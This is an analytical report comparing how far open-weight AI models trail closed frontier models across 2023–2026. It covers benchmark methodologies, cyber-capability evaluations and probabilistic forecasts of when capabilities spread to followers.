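In 2026 several groups measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and their estimates range from about six weeks to ten months. The groups tested many of the same models, but they used different tests, counted from different dates and had different rules for when a follower has caught up, which explains much of the spread.

### The age of a score

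For a follower's model released on date *D* with score *S*, the capability lag is

lag = *D* − *T*

where *T* is the earliest date on which a leader released a model that scored *S* or more. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this rule to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs a set of tests on each new model and combines the results into one score.

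Z.AI released GLM-5.2, which scored 51, on 16 June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first closed model to score that high, came out on 5 March, so GLM-5.2 was 103 days (3.4 months) behind. By 16 June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best closed model, had scored 60.

The 3.4-month lag is the time since the leading model first reached GLM-5.2's level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls the time open models will need to gain the missing nine points the forward-looking gap. That gap can't be measured until an open model scores 60. If the leader has just made an unusually large jump, the wait can be much longer than the lag suggests.

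The lag also depends on the end date used. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which allows comparisons between models from different years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on it, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi 52 days later, on 23 October, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It published the weights on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 reached that level. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no open-weight model had improved on Kimi in the meantime.

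A follower's lag grows by a day each day until its next release. If a follower is two months behind on each release day and releases a model every four months, its average lag is 2 + 4/2 = 4 months. Lags measured on release days are therefore smaller than lags averaged over time, even for the same models.

### Epoch AI's three and four months

Epoch AI publishes averages, using a scale of its own called the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The scale rests on a statistical model in which each benchmark has a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*, and a model with capability θ is expected to score

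1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the known scores at once, so it can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the average lag since January 2023 was about three months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). In May 2026 it estimated a lag of four months for the year so far. The average score gap was seven points in the earlier study and eight in the later one.

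This is poor evidence that open models were falling further behind. Four months is well within the October interval, and Epoch AI had switched from averaging over score levels to averaging over days. The eight-point gap in scores is also consistent with the lag. The best closed score rose from about 159 in April 2026 to 174 in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 set Epoch AI's record. At that pace of roughly 2.3 points a month, closed models gain eight points in about three and a half months.

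The rule for ties makes a larger difference. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI refits the index many times on random resamples of the test results. It counts an open model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. Under a similar rule, DeepSeek-V2 had caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. If Epoch AI had required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the four-month gap in its 2026 study would have been six months.

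Either rule is defensible, but a strict one treats noise as a real difference, and a loose one counts the follower as caught up when the result is uncertain. Raschka and yaroslavvb made no allowance for ties, so their figures are more comparable to Epoch AI's six months than to its four.

### Which tests count

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the model was about a month and a half behind the American frontier on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on ECI. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calculated both figures, using preliminary results for ECI. Its preferred measure is ECI because 58% of the Intelligence Index's weight comes from agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 is good at.

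K3's lag varied widely by skill. It beat every other model, including Fable 5, in a public web design contest, but on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. A model's score on an index that combines such results depends on how the index weights them. The Intelligence Index is probably more useful than FrontierMath to a company that wants a cheap coding assistant, but FrontierMath is more relevant to whether Moonshot could do the research that OpenAI does.

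Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for K3. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. None of the 35 tested cyber skills or work with very long documents, and very few tested mathematics.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index but ahead of it on the Intelligence Index. Willison reported that Kimi scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Six weeks later, after Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, Kimi trailed the top closed models on that index by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in the index between versions, which is why Raschka did not use it.

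### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

A developer may let a public benchmark's questions slip into a model's training data, or it may train the model on thousands of similar tasks. Either way, the score rises by more than the model's ability to do new work.

A 2026 comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, was an attempt to measure how much this matters. For each benchmark, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each of a series of thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

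American government testers found a similar difference within a single model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, ran GLM-5.2 through public tests and one that it had written and kept to itself. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these percentages:

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
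| GPQA, graduate-level science | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME, competition mathematics | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |

Z.AI rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than both. Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. That makes the lag six months, compared with the 3.4 months yaroslavvb found.

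Familiarity does not explain all of the contrast in the table. Every model scores above 90% on the science and mathematics tests, so those tests could not show a large gap even if one existed. SWE-Bench Verified still leaves room for one, and GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on that test, compared with 19 on PortBench.

Private tests may also make open models look worse than they are. To keep their questions secret, the people who run these tests often avoid the Chinese developer's own service and use another company's copy of the model, which may perform slightly worse. CAISI avoided this by running the weights itself and checking that it could reproduce Z.AI's own scores on two public tests. OpenAI has also had special access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have raised closed models' scores.

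Still, Epoch AI thinks its estimate of four months may be too short, given the weaker private results. In September 2026 it tested how well models reason about 60 photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly, a subject that developers have little reason to train for. Open models were about seven months behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on a mix of tests they chose, but that their firm, SemiAnalysis, still prefers Fable for its daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

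### Cyber skills

In hacking, the lag gives defenders a head start. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures it with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. Each of the 70 narrow tasks tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model must break into by itself. One has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

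AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported the first results in July 2026, and CAISI tested the same model that month. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the gap using a cyber version of ECI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* added three new ranges in December.

| Test | Open model | Level with | Lag in months |
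|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| AISI, ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| Barry, cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 |

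The October figure looks worse than the July ones partly because it counts back from October. GLM-5.3 was already in use by late August, so about two of the six or seven months in that figure came after the model's release.

In July, open models did worse on the long attacks than on the single tasks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and because a model that stalls halfway may either lack the hacking skill for the next step or lose track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The ranges had no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-protected company.

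AISI measured lags of six to ten months in 2025, so open models have gained ground since then. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Kimi's five-month lag on the new ranges is slightly shorter. AISI warned in July that open models might not repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring, but by December Kimi had matched a later Anthropic model, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

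The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

### Open models and Chinese models

The lag between open and closed models, which differ in how developers distribute them, is separate from the lag between Chinese and American models, though people often treat the two as the same. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. It found a lag of 3.5 months for open models over almost the same period.

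The difference comes largely from Meta. In 2023 and much of 2024, its American Llama models were among the best open models, and Chinese models trailed them too. Counting only Chinese open models makes the open lag notably longer before Llama 3.1 appeared in July 2024 but hardly changes it afterwards. By 2026 the best open models were Chinese, so a single figure was a fair approximation for both the open lag and the Chinese lag. Lambert, writing about Kimi K3 in Interconnects, said that "either" gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, compares Chinese open models with the American frontier and so combines the two lags.

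The approximation fails for anyone who wants an American open model. Raschka found that the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was at the level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days (about six months) earlier. That puts Ergo about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot had not released Kimi's weights, the best open model on 3 December could have lagged by as much as 177 days, even though Chinese developers' abilities would have been the same. The lag of open models would therefore be a poor measure of China's ability if Beijing restricted publication.

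The lag is even longer for someone with one ordinary graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on such hardware matched the performance of frontier models from up to a year earlier.

### The trend since 2023

These are lags for leading open models on the day of release, in order of release:

| A closed model reached the level | An open model matched it | Lag in months | Scale |
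|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 14 | ECI |
| May 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 2.3 | Progress Index |
| March 2024 | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 9.8 | Intelligence Index |
| September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 | Progress Index |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 | SemiAnalysis's mix of tests |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 | Intelligence Index |
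| March 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 | Intelligence Index |
| April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3.1 | Progress Index |
| September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2.1 | Progress Index |

The 2024 rows are inconsistent. Llama 3.1 matched a closed model from May, but DeepSeek V3, released five months after Llama 3.1, matched one from March. Cloutier and colleagues found DeepSeek V3 about level with GPT-4o, which came out that May. Much of the 9.8-month gap may therefore come from the scale. The version of the Intelligence Index that yaroslavvb used relies on today's hard tests, on which old models score so low that their order is partly noise. On the same index, a small model called Solar Mini would have led the open models in early 2024, but yaroslavvb left it out because stronger ones were already available.

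The sources differ on whether the lag is shrinking or growing. By yaroslavvb's count, it fell from almost ten months at the end of 2024 to between two and three and a half months. Epoch AI's averages barely changed. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the record into periods because they think a single trend line is the wrong tool. Each period starts when a leading laboratory finds something new, and they measure how long open models take to match the model that started it. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they use as the start of the agent period. They conclude that the time halves with each period, but they have only three periods, and the last result depends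 on the choice of starting model. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on the study's tests.

Open models took a long time to match GPT-4, but no lag that long has recurred on general public tests. Since early 2025 the lag on these tests has mostly been two to five months, and the changes within that range are no larger than the differences between indexes.

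### Models that stay inside the laboratory

All these measurements start from the day a leader released its model. But a laboratory has a model for some time before anyone outside can use it. If what matters is who had the ability first, then

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay is the time between having the model and releasing it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before it released the model. They estimate about 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos, if that was in mid-February 2026, and the release of Fable 5.

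Accounting for the time models spend in internal use can change the measured gap considerably. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, 175 days after the release of Fable 5, whose level it matched. But Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that it was about as capable as Fable 5 (161 on ECI, compared with 160). Anthropic may therefore have had this level of ability 280 days before Amazon published Ergo. The gap between the two companies would be shorter by however long Amazon had Ergo internally before publishing it. The 280 days is also an upper estimate because the February version of Mythos Preview may not have been the one that Anthropic offered to selected customers in April.

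If leaders hold their models back longer than they used to, the measured lag shrinks even if no follower improves. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that this may explain part of Kimi K3's apparent success. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because the law on releasing models with dangerous cyber or biological skills was unclear, and that American laboratories' more thorough safety testing could add another month to the delay. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new, and GPT-4's was nearly twice as long as the one they estimate for Mythos. Two delays are too few to show a trend in either direction.

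The delay matters less to a hospital or bank that worries about attackers. Its time to prepare runs from the day defenders can use the closed model to the day an equivalent can be downloaded, and a model that only Anthropic's staff can use does not help it patch anything. A government that wants to know how far its rivals are behind its own laboratories needs the internal dates from both sides. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after it began selling access, but it had the model for some unknown time before that.

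## Forecasting the spread of the next capabilities

Since early 2025, the best open-weight models have mostly trailed the best closed ones by two to five months on general tests. The simplest forecast is that the next capability will spread with the same delay. This is a sensible starting point, but it assumes that leaders keep releasing their best models, that Chinese developers keep publishing theirs, and that chips stay about as scarce as they are now. The older industries and some probability theory help to show how much the forecast would change if one of these conditions changed.

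A forecast also needs an event that somebody can check. "Anyone can download a model that scores as high as Claude Fable 5.2 on the Progress Index" can be checked, while "China catches up" is too vague. The delay in the first example is counted from the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

### Which past cases to use

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new one will go. The histories of cars, trains and chips are useful mainly for predicting who will be able to build frontier models. Building them still takes tacit skill, equipment that few companies sell, and research by the follower itself, all of which mattered in the older industries too.

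Ben Cottier found similar obstacles in AI in his 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which followed OpenAI's GPT-3 and eight similar models. Compute was the main obstacle for followers, and finding people who could train such models came next. Data and ideas were much smaller obstacles because data was cheap and developers published most of the ideas. Cottier estimated that a developer with about $2 million for compute could replicate GPT-3 only with talent and hardware that the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, it could afford more failures and would need only about four people with two years' experience between them. Money could make up for some missing skill, much as companies in Teece's study could pay more to move a technology faster.

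Other features of the older industries don't carry over to AI. Model files are easy to copy, so the ability to run a model spreads much further than the ability to build one. Cottier estimated in 2022 that hundreds to thousands of people could run a GPT-3-like model on their own set-up, but he knew of no university, very small company or state laboratory that had built one by itself. Replicating a model was also relatively cheaper. Meta's OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, cost about $6 million in compute, including trial runs, compared with $49 million for GPT-3. That is 12% of the original cost, compared with an average of 65% in Mansfield's sample, though Meta had newer chips.

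AI products also replace one another within months. This makes lags in years hard to compare across industries, but lags in product generations are easier. Cloutier and colleagues give the average time between frontier releases in each of their three periods, so their catch-up times can be converted into releases:

| Period | Time for open models to match the period's first closed model | Average time between frontier releases | Lag in releases |
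|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agents | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

The lag in months fell by more than two-thirds, while the lag in releases hardly changed. SMIC was about three generations behind TSMC at the end of 2025, which is similar to the lag in AI releases. The similarity may be a coincidence, since a new AI model is usually a smaller step than a new chip process, but it suggests that followers in both industries need a few of the leader's product cycles to catch up.

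The most useful past cases for comparison depend on who is trying to catch up. A company that already trains large models resembles Samsung or SMIC. A country with no such company is closer to the Chinese partners in car joint ventures, which took 15 to 22 years to start selling cars under their own names. High-speed rail has no good counterpart in AI, because no leading developer sells its training know-how the way Kawasaki and Alstom sold their rail know-how.

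### The 0.70 ratio on a 12-month cycle

If a leader spends 12 months developing a model, a follower that matches the average copier in Mansfield's data, who took 70% as long as the innovator, needs

0.70 × 12 = 8.4 months.

Those months run from the follower's start, so if it begins *h* months before the leader's release, then

lag = 8.4 − *h*

A follower that waits for the release will be 8.4 months behind, and one that starts four months earlier will be 4.4 months behind. To match the four-month average lag that Epoch AI measured, a follower would have to start about 4.4 months before the release.

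GPT-3 shows how much the starting date matters. Cottier found that DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build such a model, but didn't know how useful it would be. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Today's followers already know how useful these models are, and most of them are training their own next model when the leader releases one, so it is hard to say when they started.

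The ratio also varied so widely that, on a 12-month cycle, about half of Mansfield's products would take less than 4.8 months or more than 12 months to imitate. Direct measurements of AI lags are more precise, so the ratio adds little to a forecast about companies already in the race. It is more useful for checking bold claims. For example, at a ratio of 0.70, a follower that wants to be only one month behind must start 7.4 months before the release, when the leader is less than halfway through its own 12-month project.

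### Several channels at once

A follower can reach a capability through its own research, by hiring people who know how the leader did it, or by stealing the weights. Suppose that each channel has a constant hazard rate, the chance per month that it succeeds if it hasn't yet, and that the channels are independent. Take rates of 1/12 for research, 1/18 for hiring and 1/36 for theft. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. The rates add up:

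1/12 + 1/18 + 1/36 = 1/6 per month

The first success takes six months on average (one divided by the total rate), although the fastest channel alone would take 12. The chance of success within *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/6).

| Channels open | Mean wait | Chance within 6 months | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 months | 63% | 86% |
| Theft closed | 7.2 months | 57% | 81% |
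| Research closed | 12 months | 39% | 63% |

With these rates, perfect security would delay the follower by little more than a month. Closing the fastest channel, the follower's own research, would double its wait, but no government can stop a foreign laboratory from doing research. A leader gains less from blocking any one channel as the number of channels grows.

However, the channels are unlikely to be independent. If leaders become more secretive, research and hiring both get harder. Suppose the total rate is equally likely to be 1/4 or 1/12 a month. The average rate is still 1/6, but the mean wait rises from 6 months to (4 + 12)/2 = 8 months, and the chance that the follower still lacks the capability after two years rises from 2% to 7%. A forecaster who treats the channels as independent will therefore be too confident that one of them will succeed soon.

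Channels can also replace one another. If a laboratory loses its fastest channel and responds by putting more effort into hiring, raising the rate for that channel from 1/18 to 1/12, the mean wait is nine months instead of 12.

A constant rate also makes success as likely in the first week as in the tenth month, but even a well-informed laboratory needs time to train a model. A more realistic version adds a minimum delay before any channel can succeed.

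### Knowledge and chips together

To build a model, a follower needs both the knowledge and the chips, so the later of the two sets the date. If the waits for knowledge and chips are independent, with constant rates and means of *a* and *b* months, the mean time until the follower has both is

*a* + *b* − 1/(1/*a* + 1/*b*)

Using the same invented rates for knowledge:

| Mean wait for knowledge | Mean wait for chips | Mean wait for both |
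|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 6 months |
| 12 months | None | 12 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 18 months |

Closing the fastest knowledge channel doubles the wait for a follower that already has chips, but adds only four months for one still looking for them. Secrecy therefore works best against rivals with plenty of compute, such as other American laboratories. Export controls can make a larger difference than secrecy against a follower that lacks chips.

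If one rich backer tends to supply knowledge and chips together, the follower waits less. In the extreme case, where the two always arrive on the same day, the wait in the last row falls from 18 months to 12. So dependence between arrival times lengthens the wait when any one channel is enough, and shortens it when the follower needs two things.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Cottier gave a 70% chance that the top three language-model developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less of their work. The forecast was right, since OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave few technical details and Google's Gemini models are closed. A common score for a probability forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Cottier's forecast scores 0.09, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

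Cottier was less accurate about deployment compute and the channels through which models spread. He estimated that the largest worthwhile deployment of a GPT-3-like model would take about 20% as much compute as developing it. By 2025, OpenAI was using about as much compute to serve customers as for research and training. Cottier also set aside leaks and espionage because they had not mattered so far, but LLaMA leaked within months. His list of channels also omitted distillation. Forecasts based on past cases can easily miss a channel that nobody has used yet.

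Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made bolder predictions in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expected "far more divergence" between closed and open models, because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. He also expected American laboratories to leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. Open models have not fallen far behind on general tests, so the first prediction has not come true so far. Nobody has shown publicly that the second did.

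The two predictions are hard to test because they are linked. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked, and he thought leaks would be the most likely way for China to stay competitive. On that view, a small gap is a sign of leaks. But the gap could also be small because followers learned enough from published work and from distilling the leaders' models, even though the leaders became secretive as he expected.

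In the AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, China steals the weights of the leading American model around early 2027 and stays nearly level, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That date hasn't arrived, but the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judges that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It also finds the leading American companies within two months of one another, whereas the scenario had assumed they would be three to nine months apart. At 65% of the predicted pace, the theft would come about 34 months after publication instead of 22, in early 2028. This adjustment is only rough, because a theft need not wait for progress on benchmarks.

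State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) also predicts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model. The report's yearly forecasts have a strict hit rate of 48% over 69 predictions. That rate is a poor guide to the chance of a theft, because many of those predictions concerned ordinary events such as listings, lawsuits and product launches. The theft prediction is also difficult to grade, because a theft that stayed secret would probably count as a miss.

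The same series has done well at predicting that followers would catch up. In 2024 it predicted that an open alternative would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests, and DeepSeek's R1 did. In 2025 it predicted that a Chinese laboratory would top a major leaderboard. Kimi K3 came first in a web design ranking the next July, and the series counted the prediction as correct. But the State of AI Report had planned to check whether such leads held across coding, reasoning and multimodal tests. K3 led in one kind of task, which satisfied the forecast's wording but only part of its intent.

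Dborin (2026) made the most precise forecast, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, by extending the shrinking lag between open-weight and closed models on the Intelligence Index in a straight line until it reached zero. On 3 December the best open-weight model still trailed the best closed ones by 11 to 12 points on that index. Dborin had expected the forecast to fail. The same calculation for 18 separate benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months and an almost flat trend. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other tests it had grown somewhat.

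In April 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel estimated when anyone would be able to download a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, giving an average date of 15 December 2026 and a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028 (Sempere, 2026). The date this happened depends on the test. At building exploits, a Zhipu model roughly matched Mythos Preview after about five months, and on cyber tasks Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the later Mythos 5 in November. Sentinel's average was therefore one to three months late, which is good given how wide the range was.

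Later in the year Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027. This was no more pessimistic than its April forecast, which gave an average date in December, because that average allows for a fair chance of a later arrival. When a reader asked about the apparent change, Sentinel named chips as the bottleneck that could break the trend.

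Forecasting platforms can correctly predict that something will happen but misjudge when. On Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024), forecasters gave an 81% chance of Yes. The question opened on 11 January 2024 and resolved Yes on 15 February. Judged only on that outcome, the forecast has a very good Brier score of 0.04. But if the chance had been the same every month for three years, 81% overall would have meant only about 5% in the first five weeks. The question also seems to have used a loose definition of "frontier", since on Epoch AI's index the first open model to match GPT-4 came that May.

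### Steady, widening or closing

The evidence for a steady lag is the strongest. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December 2025 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 the following April, a gain of 5.1 points. Over almost the same months, OpenAI gained 5.2 points, going from 154.2 with GPT-5.2 Pro to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro. A steady lag also makes sense if followers learn largely from what leaders release, because a faster leader gives them better material, though a follower that relies on this can never get ahead.

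The same gap in scores can mean a different lag in months, depending on how fast the frontier is advancing. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an eight-point gap equals a lag of nearly seven months. At the faster pace of mid-2026, it equaled about three and a half. If progress slowed again, followers would appear to fall further behind in months even if the gap in scores stayed the same.

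The case for a widening lag rests mostly on compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that the benefits of compute compound because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms. It also expects AI models to do more of the research. The company competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for these controls, so it has an interest in making this argument.

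The formula that converts a compute gap into a lag offers a check. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, an 11-fold gap corresponds to

ln 11 / ln 10 ≈ 1.04 years,

or about 12 and a half months. This matches the low end of Anthropic's range, but the formula assumes that followers learn nothing from leaders. A lead of 24 months would need a hundredfold gap. Anthropic's first scenario therefore requires the United States to block nearly every channel, including some, like published papers, that no policy proposed so far would touch.

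Secrecy and unreleased models could also widen the true gap. A laboratory can't distil a model it can't access, and if the leader keeps quiet, rivals may not learn that a new approach works. DeepMind lacked that knowledge before GPT-3. Laboratories have already kept results back on a small scale. Cottier estimated that OpenAI delayed publishing GPT-3 by four months and that DeepMind delayed Gopher by nine, partly to hold back wide access.

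Cloutier and colleagues offer the clearest trend toward a shorter lag, with open models taking half as long to catch up in each new period. Another halving would bring the time to about two and a half months. But if followers need two to three releases to catch up, the lag can halve again only if leaders release twice as often, and leaders already release every 51 days on average. Coding is the most likely area for real convergence, since Dborin found the largest gains there.

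The lag will most likely hold steady in 2027, with perhaps a 55% chance of that, a 30% chance that it widens and a 15% chance that it narrows. Widening seems more likely than narrowing because the United States began restricting chip rentals by Chinese companies in November, and leaders have more reason than before to hold back dangerous models.

### Ranges for using, running and building

The ranges in the table are judgements based on the lags and delays described above, and are measured from the day the leader announces a model with a new capability. If present conditions last, each range should contain the outcome about four times in five.

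| Ability | Likely delay | It would be shorter if | It would be longer if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using it where the leader sells | 0–3 months | A rival already sells an equal model | The leader keeps the model for its staff or chosen customers |
| Using it where the leader refuses to sell | 3–10 months | Customers get access through intermediaries | Chinese developers lack the chips to serve their models |
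| Running it independently | 3–10 months | Someone leaks or steals the weights | Beijing restricts open releases |
| Building it, for the best Chinese laboratories | 4–14 months | They get many more Nvidia chips | Leaders block distillation and the United States enforces its chip rules |
| Building it, for a rich newcomer without a team | 2 years or more | It hires an experienced group | Training costs keep rising |

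Fable 5 went on general sale about two months after the limited release of Mythos Preview, a similarly capable model. The wait to use a new capability could be far longer if its developer judged it too dangerous to sell at all. Access would then depend on whether a competitor also decided not to sell it.

The running range is longer than the two to five months that most comparisons report because it covers the forward-looking gap, which is how long the newest closed model goes unmatched. The two most recent catch-up times given above, 8.5 and 4.8 months, are gaps of this kind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index after about five months.

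The estimate of four to 14 months for building a capability comes from the gap Epoch AI has measured between Chinese and American models since 2023. Because some of the Chinese models' performance came from distilling American models, this range probably understates the time a laboratory would need to build the same capability alone. Other leading American laboratories need much less time, often under two months. The two-year figure for a newcomer is based on Meta, which took 23 months to match GPT-3 with an open model, even though it was already an experienced AI developer.

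The size of the training runs Chinese laboratories can carry out is a useful sign of change. Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China*, a thinly traded play-money market on whether this will happen before 2027, stood at 73% with less than a month to go. FLOP here means the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. In Epoch AI's data up to May 2026, the largest estimate for a Chinese model was 1.5 × 10^25, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, about a seventh of the threshold. Epoch AI's estimates for two American models were 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. These figures are speculative, and later Chinese models may have used much more, but 73% still looks high.

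The running range can be turned into a dated forecast. Suppose that no open model matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the Progress Index for the first three months, and that after that the chance is one in three each month. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, the wait would be about three months longer, since that is roughly how far the best American open model trails Kimi K3.1 Pro. Counting from early November 2026, the chances that an open model matches Fable 5.2 are:

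| By the end of | If Chinese developers keep publishing | If they stop | With a 15% chance that they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | 20% | 0% | 17% |
| April 2027 | 59% | 0% | 50% |
| June 2027 | 79% | 42% | 73% |
| September 2027 | 92% | 79% | 90% |

The zeros are too exact, because an American developer could do something unexpected. The 15% is a guess based on weighing China's lenient draft rules against its officials' talks about limiting foreign access. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes scenarios in which this might happen. In one, Beijing quietly starts checking new models for cyber skills before release. In another, developers share their best models with ministries and large Chinese companies first. The Chinese state could then run such a model on schedule while others waited.

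If the restrictions were not announced, a delay might be the first sign of them. If no open model had matched Fable 5.2 by the end of June, the probability that Chinese developers had stopped publishing would rise from 15% to about 32%, based on the same figures.
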